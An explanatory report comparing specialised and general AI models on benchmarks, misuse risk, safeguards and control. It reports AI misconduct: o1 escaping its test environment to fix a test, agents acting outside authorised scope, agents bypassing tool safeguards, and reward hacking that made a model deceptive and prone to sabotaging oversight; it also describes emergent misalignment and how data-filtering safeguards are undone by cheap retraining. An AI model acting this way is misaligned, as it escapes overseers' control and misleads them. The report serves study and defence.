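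Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, higher than either model in the table, but trailed Fable 5.2 and GPT‑6 Astra at coding, according to Hindustan Times. A model with a large enough general lead can still come first in every area. In July, Claude Fable 5 led all six of Artificial Analysis's industry indices, while the order of the models below the top tier varied by industry, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

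Benchmark rankings can underrate specialised models or omit them. Epoch AI says a highly specialised model may receive a low index score despite being very capable in its own field, and it gives no score to a model with fewer than four benchmark results. A DNA model such as Evo 2 can't answer written exam questions, so its absence from a ranking is not evidence of how well it performs in genomics.

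Buyers can partly avoid this problem by weighting the scores to match their own work. In the November figures, a software company that gives coding 90% of the weight and legal work 10% gets 41.8 for Fable 5.2 and 41.3 for GPT‑6.2 Astra. A law firm that gives legal work 80% and coding 20% gets 14.9 for Fable and 20.8 for Astra.

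## Does specialisation make misuse easier or harder?

A specialised model can help an expert do more harm, while a general assistant can help non-experts do harm. Comparing the two requires considering separately how capable a model is at a harmful task, how many people can use it, and how much other skill those people still need. For example, a protein-design program may be extremely capable but of little use to someone who can't tell whether its output makes sense.

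### Capability, access and remaining skill

Biosecurity researchers first divided AI into two groups, according to Righetti, Lukosiute and Black in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. In this division, language models "raise the floor" by making biological knowledge easier for novices to get, and biological models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. The floor refers to remaining skill and the ceiling to capability, but neither term covers access, the quantity a developer controls most directly.

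Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people can download a design tool and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, has the training to misuse it. If a general assistant guides users through the difficult parts and raises the share who can misuse the tool to 1 in 1,000, the number rises to 10,000, although the tool itself is no more capable. If the assistant's developer instead limits access to 100,000 of those people, only about 100 more people gain the ability. Almost none of the people counted here would want to do harm, but the example shows why testing the tool alone is a poor way to measure the risk.

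Narrow biology tools are usually hard to use. Users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical outputs, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. But these tools may give better results than general-purpose ones. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a study in which general-purpose DNA models were worse than more specialised ones at predicting how active a gene will be. Fine-tuning might close that gap.

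General assistants, by contrast, can create a risk of misuse without advancing biology, because they only have to reduce the skill that their users need. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* reports that several leading AI companies have concluded that their models, without safeguards, might be able to help a novice create a biological weapon. The concern is that the models could supply step-by-step knowledge that only a small group of experts used to have. The companies have added safety systems to prevent this.

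### Why does skill at code bring skill at hacking?

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to prevent. Suppose a website shows an invoice to any logged-in customer without checking whether it belongs to them. To repair the site, an engineer has to notice the missing check, confirm that one customer can see another's invoice, and add the check. An attacker needs only the first two steps. A model that couldn't do those steps would be a poor repair tool, so a developer can't easily train a model to repair vulnerabilities without also making it useful for attacks.

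Anthropic says its models have become better at reading and reasoning about code, and that this has made them strikingly good at finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. Some of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found had gone undetected through decades of human review and millions of automated tests.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, in April 2026. In the system card, Anthropic describes it as the company's most capable model to date and reports large gains on many kinds of tests. The company's red team, which looks for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model's cyber skills. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the team's explanation that these skills emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

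Outsiders can't check that account without seeing the training data, which could include a lot of security work classed as code. But a competitor reached a similar level at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines the case made by sceptics, who say that OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, another general-purpose model, matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If two companies developed this ability separately, it probably doesn't depend on unusual training. A company that concentrates on code can leave video generation out of its models, but it should expect them to gain hacking ability along with coding ability.

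### How strong are these models at attack?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran two kinds of tests on Mythos Preview. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time by requiring the model to exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to link many steps together. The table gives the results from the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

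| Test | What it involves | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | Separate technical challenges | 73% solved | No model could complete any before April 2025 |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a company network, about 20 hours' work for a person | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps |
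| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial control equipment | Not finished | No model had finished it |

The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower's network, so its failure there doesn't show that it was weak at attacking industrial equipment. In May the institute tried again with a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It was the first model to finish both ranges. A company can therefore change a model's risk considerably without renaming it.

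The ranges are easier to attack than well-defended networks because they have no staff trying to stop the attack and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had got it inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against strong defences. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might get further.

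In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Ability would grow about 2.8 times a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 then both performed well above the faster estimate. The institute doesn't yet know whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

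General coding models both raise capability and reduce the skill a user still needs. Anthropic says that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws have all dropped dramatically. This leaves access as the main factor a developer can still limit.

### Who can use the strongest cyber models?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies, and said it would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI was finishing a similar model and planned to offer it to a small set of companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic also launched Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million, to secure critical software with other companies, including rival AI developers.

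The purpose is to give defenders a head start. If a software company uses the same ability to find and repair its flaws before attackers have an equally good model, attackers will have fewer ways in. But the advantage lasts only until a comparable model reaches the public, and it doesn't protect organisations that never install the repairs, such as a hospital that keeps running unpatched software.

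A model for cyber defenders needs nearly all of an attacker's skills, so developers can tune it mainly by changing which requests it refuses. An engineer may need to demonstrate that a software flaw is real to persuade colleagues to fix it. A public assistant might refuse to help, but a version for vetted users can provide the demonstration. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is such a version of Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT‑Rosalind, which only vetted organisations may use, applies the same idea to biology. This kind of specialisation changes what a model is permitted to do, so it affects misuse only through who has access to the model.

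Sceptics think AI companies exaggerate the danger. According to Epoch AI, they point out that GPT‑5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview on many tests, yet its launch didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. Benchmarks without active defenders may also overstate what a model can do to a real company. But the lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about what would happen without any controls, because OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some misuse, defenders had some warning, and attackers may need time to adapt.

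### What did Evo 2's developers leave out?

Developers can leave dangerous data out of a biology model's training, a safeguard largely unavailable for coding models. The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model, wanted to release it openly without spreading an ability to design viruses that cause human disease, so they removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) from its training data. At first, this weakened both Evo 2's predictions of human viruses' DNA and its performance on related tasks, as intended, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

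Later tests showed that the safeguard was fragile. Righetti and colleagues describe two 2025 studies, by Black and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, in which further training on the kind of data left out restored part of the ability. They then found that an AI engineer with no background in biology could broadly repeat this result in a weekend with the help of a coding agent, though the improvement on viruses held back for testing wasn't statistically significant. They judge the present risk from Evo 2 to be low even after such changes, because other public models already do better at the tasks of concern, but they worry about future models with the same kind of protection.

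None of this showed how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody had a version of Evo 2 trained without the filter for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a different family of models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with the design of ESM‑2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one version on all the data and others on data without various sets of viral proteins. One test measured how well each model's ranking of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory results.

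| Type of protein | Gain in correlation from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all data | Same gain with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filter therefore blocked nearly two-thirds of the improvement that larger models would otherwise have made on viral proteins, and barely reduced performance elsewhere. This suggests that a narrow subject can be removed from a biology model quite precisely. But at the largest model size, a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and performance on some other families was hardly affected.

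Retraining on the missing sequences undid the filter, bringing performance back to the unfiltered level at every model size. Even the largest model needed less than $80 of chip time. By the 6 × N × T rule, that retraining took at most about 0.4% of the compute used to train the model originally. The cost rose steeply with size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But Evo 2, with up to 40 billion parameters, is already among the largest biology models, and most are far smaller.

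These results are limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used one design, and assumed that an attacker already had suitable data. Their tests also measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, which is several steps away from causing harm. There is no accepted method for converting such scores into an amount of danger.

### How common are safeguards on biology tools?

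Evo 2's developers did more than most to safeguard their model. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI's 2026 survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of them, or about 38. That share differs greatly between general and specialised models.

| | Leading general language models | Specialised biology models |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any safeguard | 95% | 1.4% |
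| Of those, share that filter requests or outputs during use | 95% | 6% |
| Most common safeguard | Filtering during use | Safety training after pre-training (65%) |

About a third of the protected biology models, or roughly six, had filtered training data. Developers of biology models also seldom check for dangers before release. Of all the models surveyed, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment and 2.3% had been tested for risky abilities. Most in each group were leading language models.

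Part of this gap exists because universities produce most biology models, and they commonly publish their work so that others can check and extend it. About 58% of the models came with the code needed to run them and 23% with their parameters, while 3.8% were available only through a service that the developer controls. Filtering requests makes sense for a service, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the filter.

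The low percentages don't show how many models are dangerous, because many of the tools design small molecules for medicines or predict ordinary proteins and may not need a safeguard. Epoch AI also used language models to extract most of the information from papers, although staff checked every safeguard found. The survey would miss any safeguard that nobody wrote about, and it didn't test whether the safeguards it recorded work.

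Webster and colleagues published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* in September 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open. About one in seven of the strongest tools was therefore both risky and available to anyone. This share is a better guide to where safeguards are missing than an average over all biology software, though ratings of potential misuse still depend on expert judgement.

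Weak safeguards on one model can also affect the many models built from it. Epoch AI found that 253 of the models in its survey were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and 58 of those started from ESM‑2. Developers who protect a popular base model could reduce the risk from models built on it, at least until someone retrains them. If they release the base model unprotected, later developers start with all of its capabilities.

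### What changes when an assistant runs the tools?

A general-purpose assistant can now supply some of the skill needed to use specialised models. It can write the scripts, run the model and explain the output. This lets far more people use a highly capable specialised model that few could operate alone, even though neither model has changed.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026), a study for the non-profit research organisation RAND, tested whether seven language-model agents could choose and operate biological tools. The agents could manage the first interactions, which could lower the expertise a malicious user needs. The researchers called for separate tests of whether agents can also produce good designs, since running a program correctly is much easier than using it to solve a hard problem.

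SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes another experiment, which compared AI agents with biologists on separate practical tasks. The biologists had PhDs and at least two years of coding experience. The leading models matched or beat them on tasks that followed well-documented technical procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that required biological creativity, and the models could not carry out the whole process. A novice could most easily find help without AI on the well-documented tasks, so part of the gain there is in speed and convenience. The steps the models could not complete still require a skilled person.

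The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to lower barriers for novices and also to extend what experts can do, by letting them combine tools and try many more designs. The forum's members sell such agents, so they have a commercial interest in how governments see the risk, but here they describe their own products as part of the problem. Righetti and colleagues add that coding agents can modify biology tools and help to build new ones. A general-purpose model that codes well can therefore help users weaken the safeguards on another developer's specialised model.

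How much new danger this creates depends partly on data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. A coding agent may remove one of the last obstacles to a harmful ability if the data is already public, but better programming won't provide new data on that scale. Righetti and colleagues think data is probably a strong bottleneck, but they are uncertain and expect its importance to vary between problems.

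Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence for controlling data. When they removed particular families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly became worse at those families and didn't compensate by generalising from other families. Restricting access to the most sensitive new data could therefore limit what outsiders can build, but it's too late to restrict data that people have already downloaded.

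Safeguards inside a single tool look less promising. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments by Barkan and colleagues at RAND which suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum recommends protection at several points, including the assistant, the tool and the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders. Monitoring also has to change, because a dangerous request in a chat may appear in one message, while an agent's work is spread over many commands and files that can each look harmless. Some AI companies are limiting how quickly the public can use agents with biology tools, according to NTI.

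### Can developers keep dangerous knowledge out of a general model?

If a general assistant is risky because it can teach a novice, its developer could try to ensure it lacks knowledge of the dangerous subject. This reverses the usual specialisation, since the model stays broad and loses one narrow area. Developers often attempt this after pre-training, by training the model to refuse or by disrupting what it has learned. A few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, can undo these methods. This matters most when a company releases the parameters, because it can't control how others modify the model.

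In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered information about biological threats out of the training data so that models would not learn it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

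To avoid handling real threats, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology. Models can score well on such tests without knowing the subject. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with about 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version in which the model didn't see the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no overall loss.

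The filtered models also withstood as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the methods applied after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could remove that kind of protection without meaning to.

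This resistance is limited, though. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the number the models were trained on, and Maiwald and colleagues calculate that the attack would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to use it. Filtering may therefore stop a casual user but not a capable group.

Filtering also didn't stop models from using information supplied by the user. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well. An assistant with web search might therefore find the information its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can search that way could read the page without an assistant, so the model adds less. That argument holds for a single fact, but it is weaker for a task that requires combining many technical sources. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse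 at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied information together.

A more active approach is to train the model to be worse at the subject during pre-training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one.

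| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage grew with model size, and a method that Glarou and Jaggi applied after pre-training never did more than 1.5 times as well as filtering. Performance on general text hardly fell, but performance on biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, got somewhat worse. Removing dangerous virology may therefore also weaken useful medicine. Suppression meant that an attack needed twenty times as many tokens, but even that total, 2.09 million, is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pre-training data.

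The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these filtered models look far weaker than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which withstood 300 million tokens of further training. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while the questions in *Deep Ignorance* required particular facts. To find out how durable a filter is, a developer would need to test for the facts and skills that matter for misuse, using a model of the size it plans to release.

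Filtering training data suits subjects where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and the model doesn't need it for other tasks. This is truer of parts of virology than of hacking, because a model that never learned to spot a missing check in a program can't fix the program either. Developers of coding models therefore have to rely more on refusals, monitoring and access controls.

A company that keeps a filtered model's parameters private can still let trusted users draw on sensitive information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the model a database of sensitive material that it can consult only when a trusted user is logged in. This design makes use of a weakness they found, which is that filtered models can still use what they read. A vetted vaccine researcher would get the full answer, while everyone else would be using a model that had never learned the sensitive material.

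## Are narrow systems easier to keep under control?

An AI system can do harm even when nobody wants it to. To keep it under control, people must be able to limit what it does, notice when it goes wrong, and correct it or shut it down. Two well-known proposals hold that this is easier with limited systems than with one system that can do everything. The first limits the task a system performs, and the second limits how many risky properties it combines. Neither requires a model trained only on narrow data.

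### Two proposals for limited systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, rather than as the single mind with its own goals that people worried about AI often picture. Each service does a bounded task, meaning it takes an input, delivers a result and stops. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which does a narrow task even though it may need deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering. It uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another.

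Together, the services could still do almost anything, because some of them would build new ones. If a hospital wanted software to schedule operations, development services would help specify, build and test it. The finished scheduler would not need the ability to change itself or build other AI. Because it would stay the same after release, its developers could test it thoroughly beforehand.

Drexler also answers an old worry, that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and gain resources, since both are useful for most goals. He argues that this applies to open-ended goals about the distant future. Surviving past the end of the task wouldn't help a system built to finish one translation, however intelligent it is. He still sees a risk that people could use bounded services to build dangerous agents, and he calls for more study of how to prevent a collection of services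 from behaving like an agent.

The second proposal comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many areas) and intelligence (being very good at mental tasks).

| Properties the system has | Aguirre's view | Example |
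|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | Among the least problematic | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality only | Among the least problematic | A small language model |
| Intelligence only | Among the least problematic | AlphaGo |
| Two of the three | More useful, but needs major efforts to manage | A brilliant general adviser that takes no actions |
| All three | Nobody should build it until it is provably safe | Full artificial general intelligence |

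Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". He wants people to keep making the important decisions. When a system acts alone, he wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but Aguirre admits that doing this for AI itself is a very ambitious goal. He concludes that Tool AI is "probably, in principle" manageable, at least while it stays about as powerful as the leading systems were when he wrote, though leading systems have since become much more capable.

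### What makes a narrow system controllable?

The case for narrow systems depends partly on the idea that acting independently in the world takes broad skills. To escape its operators' control for long, a system might have to plan, persuade people, handle money and break into computers, and AlphaGo can do none of these. But a narrow system can still do damage within its own field. For example, a faulty trading program can do harm by buying and selling faster than anyone can react.

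The case also depends on limited systems being easier to inspect and verify. Their outputs are clearly easier to check. A Go program only has to produce a move, and a few lines of ordinary software can check that the move is legal. Nobody could write a similar check for everything a general assistant might do with a computer. But AlphaGo's parameters are no easier to read than a language model's.

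Drexler accepts that individual components may remain opaque, so he relies on controlling what information and resources each one receives and where its output goes. On this view, a narrow system is controllable mainly because it has few connections to the rest of the world. A developer can lose that advantage by connecting the model to email, a bank account or the internet, even if its parameters stay the same.

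### Do tools turn into agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that limited tools won't stay limited. Gwern was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had written that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can choose to build the tool, but it also means that turning a tool into an agent may take very little work.

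Gwern expects people to do that work because they want results more than advice. A driver using Google Maps would rather arrive without driving. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, then by Amdahl's law a faster algorithm can at most double the system's speed. A competitor that removes the person can go much faster, although its staff will then struggle to step in when something goes wrong.

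Human checks can also lose their value. Gwern describes chess contests in which each player worked with a computer. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can still limit itself to giving answers, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

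This second argument counts very different things as actions. Gwern's essay includes a network's focusing on the most relevant part of a picture, which doesn't involve spending money or sending messages. Developers can therefore get some of these benefits while a person still approves everything the system does in the outside world.

The economic argument is stronger, and the industry's behaviour supports it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Claude Code and Codex, two of the most important products from companies that focus on code, are both agents.

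Drexler can partly answer this, because his proposal allows agents with bounded tasks. A customer with a broken website, for example, needs an agent that repairs it and then stops. Most businesses could probably manage with agents like that. But someone who just wants more money might prefer an agent that looks for profit anywhere, with little supervision, and a bounded agent would be a poor substitute.

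### What happens when services combine?

Many people understood Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this view leaves out foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt for many products. Developers made specialised models such as Composer 2.5 and GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 by adapting general-purpose ones. A service that looks narrow to its customers can therefore be built on a general-purpose model.

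Services built on the same base model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a company uses two AI checkers to review new software, and each misses 10% of dangerous errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of these errors will get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 10% will get past both, and the second checker adds nothing. Aguirre's guarantee would therefore have to cover the whole system, because separate numbers for its parts could be badly misleading.

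Several narrow services can also combine into a general one. A planning model that can use search, coding and payment services could research a product, build an online shop and buy advertising for it. Aguirre accepts such combinations if people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. Drexler argues that a system made of many components need not behave like one agent with one goal.

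The boundaries between services still limit the system if a person decides what each service should do next. But if a model sets the intermediate goals and passes work between the services, the collection may behave much like the general agent it was meant to replace.

### How far can a coding agent reach?

An AI agent that can write code and use the internet can act far beyond programming, even though coding sounds like a narrow job. Programs can send messages, move money, rent computers and operate machinery.

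Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a failing test in its payment system. If the agent can only edit a copy of the code, the worst it can do is propose a bad fix, which an engineer may reject. If the same model, given the same task, also has the company's cloud password and an internet connection, it could change live payments or copy customer records to another server.

Agents don't always stay within the limits people set for them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents acted outside their authorised scope.

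Under Aguirre's scheme, a leading coding agent is among the riskier systems because it is autonomous, highly capable and usually runs on a general-purpose model. Restricting its permissions makes it less autonomous without making it worse at coding, but the customer then has to approve more of its work.

In mid-2025, a contributor to an online forum speculated that emphasising coding might make models safer. Claude models could complete longer tasks, by METR's measure, than the contributor expected from their scores on a home-made test of unfamiliar problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed worse at those problems than the previous version, though better at coding. The contributor suggested that Anthropic might be trying to get as much useful ability as possible from as little general intelligence as possible, but doubted this explanation and warned that the pattern could be noise.

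Claude models later made large gains in advanced maths and robot control as well as coding, which counts against the conjecture. Even if it was right about the models of 2025, better coding skills have since made models better at hacking, so coding is hardly a safe skill to concentrate on.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can make a general-purpose model harder to control. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT‑4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and called for the end of humanity.

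To measure misalignment, the researchers had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning roughly how safe and well-intentioned it was. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions and 6% on a set of 48. The original researchers had picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the fairer figure.

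Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. When the training data contained insecure code but the requests gave an educational reason for wanting it, the model didn't become broadly misaligned either.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as the original. It also gave some misaligned answers again when its instructions mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. The educational reason had apparently linked the bad behaviour to one setting without removing it.

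### Which models does it affect?

The effect also occurs outside code. For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT‑4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers didn't. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

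Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3‑mini for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model could not have copied the behaviour from text another model had written.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on four large models. The table shows the models' average alignment scores out of 100.

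| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT‑4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models. Qwen3 lost 32 points after fine-tuning on insecure code, but 11 of those points may be due to fine-tuning in general.

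Training smaller models on insecure code often doesn't make them misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on such code, running the training twice for each model from different random starting points. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs.

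Training on bad medical advice, however, affected all 12 models in the same study. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in four models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters after training on harmful medical, legal or security advice. After training on good advice, the rate never exceeded 0.42%. Small size is therefore not a reliable protection. But medical advice is closer than code to the test questions about harm, so some of those answers may reflect what the model was directly taught.

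To separate these effects, Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out items from the field each model had trained on. Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong, such as deceiving users or giving dangerous instructions. Models trained on harmless answers to the same requests showed almost no effect.

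*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment, but its results changed with minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, mainly because of a difference in the length of the answers. When the lengths were evened out, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. This is a reason to be cautious about quick fixes, including the finding by Wang and colleagues that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

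### Why does it spread?

One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas, during pre-training, and harmful fine-tuning strengthens the bad ones. Wang and colleagues looked for these personas with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT‑4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

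Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than fine-tuning produced in any of their models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did. Since the villainous content wasn't enough by itself, the format or wording must matter too.

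Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning also makes models worse at keeping their characters distinct. They asked models to play 100 different people and answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT‑4o gave one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein put more weight on the length of training. In one run, the open model DeepSeek‑V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, stopping early prevented it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping early didn't work for bad medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier in training.

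The type of task also affects how harmful behaviour spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful answers for one combination of subject and task, such as medical tutoring. The harm spread more to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would be more likely to give harmful finance tutoring than to write harmful medical summaries.

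Each of these explanations may be partly right. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because supporters of different explanations have used different models, data and training methods.

### What does this mean for specialised models?

These experiments show that narrow training of a general-purpose model can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. But most of them used deliberately harmful data, and the harmless controls rarely had the same effect, so the results don't establish that specialisation usually causes such changes. A developer who trains a model on good code has much less reason to worry about emergent misalignment.

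Mistakes in the rewards could still cause trouble. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues cite other studies in which reward hacking did lead to broad misalignment. Coding models are particularly exposed to this risk because much of their training depends on automatic checks.

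There is much less evidence about models trained narrowly from the start. If the persona explanation is right, a protein model that wasn't trained on stories hasn't learned a villainous character to imitate. It also can't answer the questions researchers use to detect the effect, so the usual tests wouldn't work on it.

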